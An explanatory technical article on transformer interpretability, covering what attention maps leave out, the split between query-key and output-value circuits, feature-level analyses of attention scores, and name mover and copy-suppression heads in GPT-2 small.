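# What attention maps omit: value vectors, residual streams and the split between query-key and output-value circuits

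## How attention computes its output, and what an attention map shows

An attention map is a table of numbers, usually drawn as a heat map, that records how strongly each position in a text draws on every other position inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT, GPT-2 and the large language models that followed them. Each number belongs to a pair of tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes the map easy to inspect, and researchers have long used it to study how these models process sentences. But the numbers are only intermediate quantities. The network multiplies each one by a vector, adds up the products and alters the result several times before it makes a prediction, and the map doesn't show these later steps.

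### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation. A transformer first splits a text into tokens and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called the token's embedding. In the original model, each embedding has 512 entries, and the model adds to it a second vector of the same size that encodes the token's place in the sequence. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. BERT uses only the encoder half of the original design, in which each position can draw on the whole text. GPT-2 uses only the decoder half, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

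Each layer has two parts. The attention layer moves information between positions, and the feed-forward layer works on each position separately. Neither part discards the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector from it and adds that to the old one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at a position the residual stream, and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the standard form of the update at position i:

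new r_i = r_i + (attention output at i) + (feed-forward output at i)

The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Near the top of the network, the vector at the position of "nurse" may hold a lot of information from other words.

### One head, step by step

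An attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The original model has eight per layer. Let x_i be the vector that enters a head at position i: either the residual stream itself or a normalised copy of it, depending on the design of the model. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write these vectors as rows, so that matrices stand to their right. (Elhage and colleagues use columns, and their matrices stand to the left.)

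The head begins by computing three shorter vectors at each position, a query, a key and a value:

q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q,  k_j = x_j W_K + b_K,  v_j = x_j W_V + b_V

The matrices W and the bias vectors b are fixed after training, and some implementations omit the biases. In the original model each of the three vectors has 64 entries. To find out how strongly position i should read from position j, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way, and divides by the square root of the key's length in entries, d′:

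s_ij = q_i k_jᵀ / √d′

The division keeps the scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that the dot product of a query and a key has variance d′ if their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and that very large scores would push the next step into a region where training hardly changes the parameters. A decoder also sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity to exclude them.

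That next step is the softmax. It turns the scores of one reading position into positive numbers that add up to 1:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

The queries and keys determine the attention weights α_ij, which the head uses to form a weighted sum of the value vectors, z_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j. The head multiplies this 64-entry vector by an output matrix W_O to produce a vector with 512 entries, the size of the residual stream. The model then adds the result to the stream at position i.

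Multiplication by a matrix is linear: multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. One can therefore apply W_O to each value vector before the weighting. Kobayashi and colleagues define

f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O

and the output of the head becomes Σ_j α_ij f(x_j). The vector f(x_j), the projected value vector, is what position j would add to the reader's residual stream if it had all of the weight. It does not depend on the reader at all. The same f(x_j) is on offer to every position, and the weight decides how much of it each one takes. A small part of it is also common to all tokens: because the weights sum to 1, the bias b_V always adds the same vector b_V W_O to the head's output, however the weight falls.

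In a hypothetical example, a position reads from three others with scores of 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax converts to weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The residual stream has only two entries, and the projected value vectors are (0.1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 0). The output is then about (0.16, 0.49). Most of it comes from the second position, although the first has nearly three times the weight. If the first vector were (3, 0) instead, the attention map would be the same, but the output would be about (2.09, 0.49), and most of it would come from the first position.

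### Several heads, one sum

The original description of a layer with many heads does not look like a sum. It lays the outputs z_i^1, …, z_i^H of the H heads end to end in one long vector and multiplies that by a single large output matrix W^O:

o_i = [z_i^1, z_i^2, …, z_i^H] W^O

With eight heads of 64 entries the long vector has 512 entries, and W^O has 512 rows. When a row vector multiplies a matrix, its first entry multiplies the first row, its second entry the second row, and so on, and the products add up. The 64 entries from the first head thus only ever meet the first 64 rows. Cut W^O into eight horizontal blocks, W_O^1 to W_O^8, and the product falls apart into one term per head:

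[z_i^1, z_i^2, …, z_i^H] W^O = z_i^1 W_O^1 + z_i^2 W_O^2 + … + z_i^H W_O^H

The two forms are exactly equal. Elhage and colleagues note that programmers prefer the first because one large multiplication runs faster, but that the second makes the model easier to understand because it shows each head adding its own result to the residual stream independently. Many later papers on the inner workings of language models use the second form, including *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), which treats the attention block's output as the sum of its heads' outputs from the start.

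Putting the weighted sum for each head into this expression gives the formula on which the rest of the analysis depends:

o_i = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h f^h(x_j)

The superscript h marks the head, and implementations with an output bias add one more constant vector. The order of the two sums does not matter, so we can first add up what a single token j contributes through all heads, which gives the vector Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j). The attention output at position i is exactly the sum of these vectors over all tokens, plus any output bias.

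### Normalisation and the feed-forward layer

Two components remain. Layer normalisation takes a vector, subtracts the mean μ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β to each entry:

LN(v) = γ (v − μ) / σ + β

Its place in the layer differs between models. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) sets out the two common arrangements side by side, where "sublayer" stands for either the attention layer or the feed-forward layer:

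Post-norm: y = LN(x + sublayer(x))

Pre-norm: y = x + sublayer(LN(x))

The original transformer, BERT and RoBERTa are post-norm, whereas GPT-2 and many of the larger models that came after it are pre-norm. The change was made to ease training. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) showed that a freshly initialised post-norm model has large gradients near its output, so training tends to fail unless it starts with very small steps. Pre-norm models do not need this precaution. A third arrangement, examined in *Peri-LN* (2025), normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer.

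Where a model applies normalisation matters when reading its attention maps. In a pre-norm model, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, the heads operate on a normalised copy of the residual stream and add their output to the stream, which is never normalised. In a post-norm model, each normalisation rescales the whole accumulated vector, including the newly added output. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) reports that vectors in pre-norm models can grow exponentially from layer to layer. When they do, an addition of a given length changes the stream much less in late layers than in early ones.

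The feed-forward layer takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix that expands it (from 512 to 2,048 entries in the original), sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings it back to its former size:

FF(x) = max(0, x W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2

BERT and many later models use a smoother function in place of the cut at zero. Either way, the step is nonlinear, so its output can't be split neatly into one term per token, as attention's output can. The feed-forward block also holds about two thirds of a layer's parameters in typical models, according to *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023).

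### What the map plots

For a text of n tokens, the attention map of one head is an n × n table with α_ij in row i and column j. Each row adds up to 1, and in a decoder α_ij is zero whenever j > i. BERT's base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for each input. Its large version produces 384, as Vig (2019) notes in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*. Vig's tool, BertViz, draws the weights as lines between tokens, with thicker lines for larger weights, or shows all of a model's heads as a grid of thumbnails. Its most detailed view shows the individual entries of the query and key vectors. Even that view stops at the softmax, and Vig lists the value vectors among the components still to be visualized.

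Of the terms in the formula for o_i, the map plots only α_ij^h. Researchers call the part of the head that produces this number the query-key circuit, and the part that produces f^h(x_j) the output-value circuit. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), a design paper, calls the output-value circuit "the opaque half" of attention, because the entries of a value vector need not correspond to anything a person could name.

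Most basically, an attention map omits the vector f^h(x_j). A weight of 0.6 on "nurse" shows that the head draws mainly on that position, but not whether it passes on the word's meaning, its grammatical number, its place in the sentence or something that has no name. The map also omits the vector's length and direction. Length scales the contribution as directly as the weight does, which is the starting point for norm-based analysis. Direction matters because a softmax never produces a negative number, so every cell of the map looks like a contribution in favour of something. The vectors can point in opposite directions, and the contributions of two tokens with large weights may cancel almost completely.

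Heads can also cancel one another's outputs, because the residual stream receives only their sum. Each attention map covers a single head, so it can't show this cancellation. Averaging a layer's maps is a common shortcut, but it doesn't show the cancellation either, and it gives a head that writes long vectors the same weight as one that writes almost nothing.

An attention map has no cell for the residual term, the old vector at position i that the model adds to o_i outside the attention formula. The diagonal cell α_ii, which is easy to mistake for the residual term, gives the weight on the position's own value vector. That is a separate contribution, which passes through W_V and W_O. A head could therefore put no weight on the diagonal and still leave the position's old content largely unchanged. Normalisation also rescales either the head's input or the sum, and the feed-forward layer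 follows. That layer processes each position separately, but the vector it receives already mixes several tokens, and it can strengthen one token's share and weaken another's.

Finally, an attention map labels column j with the token at position j. In the first layer, x_j contains only that token and its position, but from the second layer on it also contains information from other tokens. A high weight in the "nurse" column in layer 8 means that the head reads the residual stream at that position, and the information it reads there may have come from a pronoun ten words away.

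### The dispute of 2019

Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer, suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Two years later, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) called attention "naturally interpretable" in *What Does BERT Look At?*. In one BERT head, the highest attention weight from a direct object went to its verb in 86.8% of cases, while guessing the word at the best fixed distance was right in 40.0%. This is good evidence of where the head reads, but many readers made the stronger claim that such maps are evidence of why a model gives its answer.

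Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged the claim that attention weights explain a model's predictions. In classifiers built on LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text word by word, they found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without training a model that would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such models, they still found alternative weights, but these differed less from the originals. They also argued that whether attention counts as explanation depends largely on whether an explanation must be faithful to the computation or only plausible.

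The exchange applies only in part to transformers, which have many layers, many heads and a residual stream, because the disputed results came from recurrent classifiers with a single attention layer. One finding still carries over. On film reviews, the correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance was about 0.37 with the LSTM, but about 0.65 with a simpler network that did not mix the words before attention. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM's vector for each word already held information about the others, so the weight on a vector did not reflect the importance of that word alone.

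## The query-key and output-value circuits of an attention head

Elhage and colleagues introduced the split between the query-key (QK) circuit, which sets where a head reads, and the output-value (OV) circuit, which sets what it passes on. They derived it by rewriting the formula for a head in terms of only two matrices.

### Two matrices per head

Set the biases aside and put the definitions of the query and the key into the score:

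s_ij = (x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)ᵀ / √d′ = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d′

W_Q and W_K appear only as the product W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ. Likewise, W_V and W_O appear in the projected value vector x_j W_V W_O only as the product W_OV = W_V W_O. Queries, keys and values are intermediate results, so the head can be described completely without them.

Now stack the vectors of all n positions as the rows of a matrix X. The whole head becomes

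head(X) = A X W_OV, with A = softmax(X W_QK Xᵀ / √d′)

where the softmax works row by row and A is the attention map written as a matrix. A stands to the left of X, so it mixes rows: row i of AX is a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. W_OV stands to the right, so it transforms each row separately, and in the same way at every position. The order makes no difference, because (AX)W_OV = A(XW_OV).

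Elhage and colleagues write the operation as A ⊗ W_O W_V, with the last two matrices reversed because their vectors are columns. The symbol ⊗ (a tensor product) means that A acts across positions and W_O W_V acts on the entries of each vector. This operation is much more restricted than an arbitrary linear map. For a text of ten tokens in the original transformer, X holds 5,120 numbers, and an arbitrary linear map to an output of the same size has about 26 million coefficients. A head has only 100 attention weights and one 512 × 512 matrix. It applies that same matrix to the vector from every position, so it can't transform the vector from position 3 in one way and the vector from position 5 in another, except by weighting them differently.

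Both matrices also have low rank, so they respond to only a limited number of independent directions. In the original transformer, W_OV has 262,144 entries, but its rank is at most 64 because its output is computed from a value vector with 64 entries. The rank of W_QK is also at most 64, because queries and keys have 64 entries each. The value vector at position j therefore stays the same if x_j changes only along the other 448 of the residual stream's 512 directions. Elhage and colleagues say that head size is typically between a tenth and a hundredth of the width of the stream. Programs keep the factors of each matrix separate, since at the original transformer's sizes, multiplying by W_V and then W_O takes a quarter of the computation of multiplying by W_OV.

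W_K and W_V can read different directions. For example, a head could attend to a word because it is the subject of the sentence, but pass on only whether the word is singular or plural.

The individual entries of a value vector have no fixed meaning either. Replacing W_V with W_V M and W_O with M⁻¹ W_O, for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, changes the value vectors but leaves W_OV and the head's output the same. In models such as BERT and GPT-2, queries and keys can be changed in a similar way without affecting the output, so displays of individual query and key entries, like the most detailed view in BertViz, depend partly on an arbitrary choice of axes.

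### Linear once the pattern is fixed

If A stays constant, the head is linear in X, so the output for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their outputs. Elhage and colleagues use this in a thought experiment where one runs the model once, records every head's attention pattern, and then runs the model again with those patterns in place of the ones it would compute. In a model without feed-forward layers, and ignoring normalisation, the final predictions in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and one can divide them exactly among those tokens.

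In an ordinary run, X enters the formula three times, through the queries, the keys and the values. Doubling X doubles the value vectors but quadruples the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 8, 4 and 0, and the weights change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0. (In a real model, normalisation would undo the doubling, but not other changes to the input.) An analysis with frozen patterns gives an exact account of how the tokens of one text contributed to one output, but it does not predict the effect of replacing a word, because the new word would also change the pattern.

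### A one-layer model as a set of tables

Elhage and colleagues applied the split to the simplest model that has attention at all, with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer. Write the text as a matrix T with one row per token, in which each row has a 1 in the column of its token and 0 elsewhere. The embedding matrix W_E turns tokens into vectors. At the other end, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts these into probabilities for the next token. The model is then

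logits = (T W_E + Σ_h A^h T W_E W_OV^h) W_U

Multiplying out the bracket gives

logits = T W_E W_U + Σ_h A^h T (W_E W_OV^h W_U)

This step, which the paper calls path expansion, rewrites a chain of layers as a sum of paths from input to output. The first term is the direct path, on which a token reaches the output without passing through any head. This path uses only the current token, so it can learn only which tokens tend to come next, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Each of the other terms is the contribution of one head.

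Each head now reduces to two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key table, W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ, gives the score between any reading token and any token it might read, before division by √d′ and ignoring position encodings. The output-value table, W_E W_OV W_U, gives the amount that reading a token adds to the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most the head dimension.

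A large entry in the first table combined with a large entry in the second gives what Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram: a source token, a gap, the present token, and a next token that becomes more likely. In one example, the source token is "Israel", the present token is "K", and the head makes "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", more likely. Another example arises because the model's vocabulary has a single token for "Ralph" after a space but splits it into "R" and "alph" without the space. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and make "alph" more likely. Most heads in these small models largely copied in this way, making the tokens they read more likely. The next section explains how to measure copying.

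Because each head multiplies an entry for the pair (source, present) by an entry for the pair (source, next), it can't treat all three tokens jointly. The paper's example is the word "keep", which can lead to "keep … in mind" or "keep … at bay". Suppose that "in" reads "keep" with weight 0.5 and "at" reads it with weight 0.4, and that reading "keep" adds 2 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay" at full weight. These invented numbers give:

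| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| keep … at | 0.8 | 1.2 |

"Bay" gains more than "mind" in both rows, and no other choice of weights and entries would reverse the order in only one row. A head that supports both idioms must also support "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Other parts of the model can compensate. For example, the direct path could lower "bay" after "in", but it would do so in every text, with or without "keep". Elhage and colleagues often found such unwanted combinations in their models, but did not measure how much they reduced accuracy. The problem isn't visible in the attention map, because attending to "keep" is right in both texts and the unwanted boost comes from the output-value table.

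### How separable the circuits are

The LessWrong post *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* objects to reading a one-layer model's tables as a list of skip-trigrams. The query-key table gives scores, but the output depends on the weights that the softmax computes from them, and each weight depends on the scores of all the positions the head can read. If "keep" has a score of 3 and nine other tokens have a score of 0, "keep" receives a weight of 0.69. If the score of one of the nine rises to 4, the weight on "keep" falls to 0.24, though its own score has not changed. The amount "keep" adds to the prediction therefore also depends on unrelated words in the context.

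This competition also lets a head behave conditionally. If it scores one kind of token much higher than another, it attends to the first kind when one is present and to the second otherwise. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a trained model with two heads solved its task with nested conditions of this kind. How often heads in large models do the same is an open question, according to *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for browsing the behaviour of single heads.

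The two circuits also read the same residual stream. Anything an earlier layer writes at position j can change how strongly other positions read from j, what they receive from it, or both. To separate these effects, researchers have to intervene inside the head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". The model normally continues with "Sally". They removed the information that Sally is an aunt's name from the keys of selected heads and left the values unchanged. "Sally" was still available to copy, but the model predicted generic names for aunts.

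Position adds another complication. In place of added position vectors, most current language models use rotary encoding, which, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, acts on the queries and keys and leaves the residual stream alone. It rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. When the two meet in a dot product, only the difference between the rotations matters:

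s_ij = x_i W_Q R_(i−j) W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ / √d′

R_(i−j) is a rotation matrix that depends on the distance between the two positions. A head with this rotation has a different query-key matrix for each distance, so the same two vectors can have a high attention score when they are adjacent but a low one when they are fifty tokens apart. W_OV contains no rotation, so the vector a position passes on does not depend on its distance from the position attending to it.

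Newer designs also tie heads together. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, while each has its own query matrix and its own block of the output matrix. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads but 8 sets of keys and values. The formula A X W_OV still holds for each head, but the four heads in a group take the same value vector from each position and differ only in how they weight it and where they write it. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 compress each 7,168-entry vector to 512 numbers and compute both keys and values from those (McCormick, 2025, *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention*), so the keys and values can't draw on entirely separate information.

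These designs leave the factored form intact, but an output gate can break it. A gated head computes a vector g_i from the reading position and multiplies the weighted sum z_i by it, entry by entry, before the output matrix. Position j then contributes

α_ij x_j W_V diag(g_i) W_O

where diag(g_i) is the matrix with the entries of g_i on its diagonal. The matrix between x_j and the output now depends on i, so two readers that give a token the same weight can receive different vectors from it. If the gate is a single number per head, it only rescales the attention weights, which then no longer add up to 1. A later section describes experiments with such gates in connection with attention sinks.

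### Which features matched

A high attention weight from "Aunt" to "Sally" shows that a query and a key had a large dot product. It doesn't show which properties of the two positions produced it, because the dot product is a single number. But the dot product is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. So if both vectors are sums of meaningful parts, the dot product is a sum over pairs of those parts.

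Kamath and colleagues obtain the parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Researchers call these directions features and label them by the texts in which they are active, for example "name of an aunt or uncle". Let c_ia be the strength of feature a at position i and u_a its direction. Apart from terms for a constant offset and for whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, the score is

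s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b c_ia c_jb (u_a W_QK u_bᵀ) / √d′

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one pair of features, one from the query position and one from the key position.

Several feature matches can contribute to one attention weight, but an attention map shows only their combined effect. In a version of the text with "Aunt Mary Sue", the heads that retrieve "Sue" responded to a "Mary" feature matching a "token after Mary" feature and, separately, to the aunt-or-uncle feature being present on both the query and key sides. The cross terms between the two matches were weak.

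In another case, the same link between two words served opposite purposes in different heads. Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. Some heads, called concordance heads, attended strongly from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, while discordance heads did so when they clashed. On an attention map, both would look like an ordinary link between an adjective and a noun. To test this account, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only on the query side of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is strong evidence for this pair of words, and the same heads behaved similarly on a sum, but it is unknown how many kinds of fit they can check.

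The match may not involve the visible token at a position. Luger and colleagues found a head in the same model that attended from "Ivory", in a passage about Zambia that mentions the Ivory Coast, to the unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The largest term in the score paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature that an earlier head had written at the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. They had already seen that this head attends to things that do not belong. In 98% of 185 test sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, it attended from the country to the single foreign city more strongly than to any of the country's own. Real text fit this rule less neatly, and they regard the rule as only part of what the head does.

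Feature pairs explain attention scores, but explaining the attention weights would also require explaining why other positions scored lower. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for those positions, including the negative ones, but have no automatic way to find the terms that matter. Errors in the autoencoder also carry over into the method's explanations.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the autoencoder by starting from a property that the researcher chooses. For each query q, they pick a key k⁺ that agrees with it on the property and a key k⁻ that doesn't, and keep everything else about the two keys the same. They multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, average over many examples, and subtract:

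ΔC = average of qᵀk⁺ − average of qᵀk⁻

This leaves the part of the match that comes from the chosen property. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent pairs of directions ordered by size, then gives the directions that carry the property in the queries and in the keys.

Lee and colleagues checked this on small trained heads with inputs built from two known properties. When the head had enough dimensions for both properties, the method found the right number for each. Swapping the parts of two keys that lay in the recovered directions moved all of the attention from one position to the other, while swapping along random directions had a much smaller effect. When the head had too few dimensions, it represented both properties in shared directions, and the method no longer recovered them correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, they report low-dimensional subspaces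 for categories, in heads that pick the members of a category out of a list, and for binding, which links items that belong together in a text. The method finds only properties that researchers choose to test, but it shows how much of an attention score those properties leave unexplained.

Other work starts from the weights. *Attention Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* rebuilds the one-layer model's two tables for a middle layer of a larger model, with about 16,000 autoencoder features in place of the vocabulary. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) applies the singular value decomposition to the query-key matrix and finds that a head can encode what it responds to in combinations of a few resulting directions. This would allow the head to respond to more things than the matrix's rank suggests.

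### Heads as units of analysis

All of these methods, like the attention map, examine one head at a time, but there is growing evidence that a head is not always a natural unit. Luger and colleagues describe a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier research had linked to measuring line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one, as that research had found. But it also joins the pieces of long words, and it attends from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1", which is a separate token. The queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviours form separate clusters. For years, the head responds strongly only from 1000 to 1986, which neither its attention maps nor its feature pairs had revealed.

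A single neuron can write along only one direction, so if it responds to unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write in as many directions as its rank allows, so it can keep several behaviours distinct on its own, though its attention map for one text may show only one of them. Luger and colleagues also examined a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. It was active in many other kinds of text, but seemed to have one general behaviour rather than several: copying whatever content the model had marked as relevant. They do not consider this settled.

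One computation can also be spread over several heads, because different ways of dividing it can add the same sum to the residual stream. Suppose two heads have the same W_OV. If one gives a token a weight of 0.6 and the other gives it 0, the token contributes the same amount to their combined output as if both had given it 0.3. Training on the output alone doesn't favour either arrangement, although the attention maps differ.

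*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, an ICML 2026 paper, studies this freedom where the correct computation is known. It trains transformers on sequences generated by several independent hidden processes. The networks have to track each process separately, and they represent the processes in orthogonal parts of the residual stream, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) examines in detail. Some heads specialised in one process, while others shared a single process or contributed to several at once. This division of work depended on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training. The paper therefore proposes a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines the attention patterns with what the output-value circuits write into the part of the stream that belongs to one process. The measure matched the theory even where the individual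 maps could not be interpreted. It is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody knows the correct parts of the stream in advance.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, looked for such parts in the weights of a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, trained so that only a few matter for any given input. It treats the matrices of all heads in a layer as one, so a piece may lie within a single head or extend over many. In the attention layer they examined most closely, every query and key piece extended over more than one head, and the value and output pieces seemed to spread similarly. They call this weak evidence, because a piece may have some weight in a head without doing anything there.

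One head in the layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. Several other heads also read recent tokens, though less strongly. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended substantially to them, while removing other query pieces had no distinguishable effect. The heads thus share a mechanism for choosing where to read, but they seem to pass on different information because their output-value circuits read from largely separate parts of the residual stream.

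Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours make sense only when several heads are viewed together, but wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example from a real large language model. The result from Bushnaq and colleagues falls short of such an example. They show that, in one small model, the boundaries of the behaviour of reading the previous token do not follow those of the head. But this behaviour can be recognised in a single head, and they do not show that the heads are unintelligible separately.

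*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares models that differ only in their random starting weights. It finds that heads in the middle layers vary the most between training runs, and that the differences grow in deeper models. The residual stream is comparatively stable. A description of a particular middle-layer head may therefore apply to one trained model but not to another that started from different weights, even if their residual streams carry much the same information.

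## What a head writes: reading the output-value circuit

The output matrix W_O plays no part in computing a head's attention weights. Flipping the sign of every entry in W_O would leave the head's attention map unchanged but reverse everything the head adds to the residual stream. Training produces pairs of heads that differ in nearly this way. Both attend to the same word, but one makes that word more likely as the next token while the other makes it less likely.

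### Name movers and negative name movers

In the best-known case, Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary" (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). Across 100,000 sentences of this form, the model preferred the right name to the other one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

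Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find the heads that act directly on the answer. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a version containing three unrelated names. The change could reach the model's output only by routes that avoid other attention heads. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 shrank the gap between the two names most (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). Replacing those of heads 10.7 and 11.10 widened the gap, so these two heads had been reducing the model's preference for the right answer.

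The first three, which the paper calls name mover heads, attend from the last position to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. The other two, the negative name mover heads, also attend to names but differ in their output-value circuit, which Wang and colleagues tested separately from the attention weights. They took the residual stream at the position of a name, after the first feed-forward layer, multiplied it by the head's W_OV, and applied the final normalisation and the unembedding to get logits. This simulates a head that gives the name all of its attention. For each name mover, the name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they first reversed the sign of W_OV, and the name then reached the top five in 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head. Without that reversal,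 a negative name mover that reads "Mary" pushes the logit for "Mary" close to the lowest in the vocabulary.

Within a single name mover, the attention map is a good guide to the size of the effect. Across 500 sentences, the attention weight on a name and the amount written in that name's direction had a correlation above 0.81. But the map does not show whether the effect is positive or negative. Heads 10.0 and 10.7 are in the same layer, so averaging that layer's maps combines their attention to "Mary" even though they have opposite effects on the prediction.

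Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions, because training heavily penalises a confident wrong prediction. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on its own and described its behaviour more specifically. In copy suppression, when earlier layers favour a token that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. In the example, heads 9.6 and 9.9 have already written "Mary" into the stream at the last position when layer 10 begins, so head 10.7 attends to the earlier "Mary" and lowers its logit. Its attention to "Mary" therefore depends on what the model is about to predict, as well as on the word itself.

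Copy suppression also helps explain why, when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads that normally contribute little took over the copying. With the name movers gone, head 10.7 has less of a prediction to suppress, so it pushes against "Mary" less, which makes up part of the loss. One of McDougall's co-authors independently found copy suppression while studying this kind of backup behaviour.

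### Projecting the circuit onto the vocabulary

The test with names is a special case of a more general method, which reads W_OV through the table W_E W_OV W_U from the previous section. Sorting the row for "Mary" shows which next-token logits the head would raise or lower most when it attends to "Mary". Only differences within a row matter, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

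This table is exact in a one-layer model without feed-forward layers or normalisation, but in a deeper model it is approximate at both the head's input and its output. The input to a head in layer 9 is a residual stream that nine layers have already changed, and it may have little in common with the token's embedding. Wang and colleagues partly allowed for this by starting from the residual stream after the first feed-forward layer.

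The unembedding shows what a vector would do if it went straight to the prediction, but many heads write information that only later layers use, and this can look like noise when projected onto the vocabulary. *Legible-by-Construction* gives an example from a conventional 12-layer model that continues "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The outputs of two late feed-forward layers projected onto recognisable groups of words, superlatives in one case and words such as "hell" and "dead" in the other. The attention heads promoted apparently unrelated tokens, and "worst" ranked below 44,000th in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The projection can't show whether the heads wrote nothing of interest or wrote something the vocabulary can't express.

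The table also leaves out the query-key circuit, so a large entry may belong to a token that the head never attends to. A small entry is ambiguous too because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, another head may attend to the same token and perform the same function.

Researchers can also search the table for a particular relation. To test whether a head maps countries to capitals, they take a list of pairs, such as "France" and "Paris", and check whether each capital has one of the highest entries in its country's row. Elhelo and Geva (2024) proposed inferring the functions of heads from their parameters in this way. The method doesn't run text through the model, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of example sentences. But it can't identify a function that isn't on the list of relations. Because it uses the same table, it has the same weaknesses in early and middle layers.

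### Eigenvalues as a test for copying

With billions of entries per head, a summary is useful. Elhage and colleagues looked for one that would detect copying, which was common in their small models. They used eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches or reverses without turning. Let M = W_E W_OV W_U, and let t be a row vector that gives every token in the vocabulary a number. Then t is an eigenvector of M if

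t M = λ t

for some number λ, the eigenvalue. Suppose that t is positive for plural words and negative for singular ones, and that λ is positive. Reading plural words then raises the logits of plural words and lowers those of singular ones, and reading singular words does the reverse. If λ is negative, the head works against whatever it reads. Copying in this sense can concern a single word, its spelling variants or a whole grammatical class.

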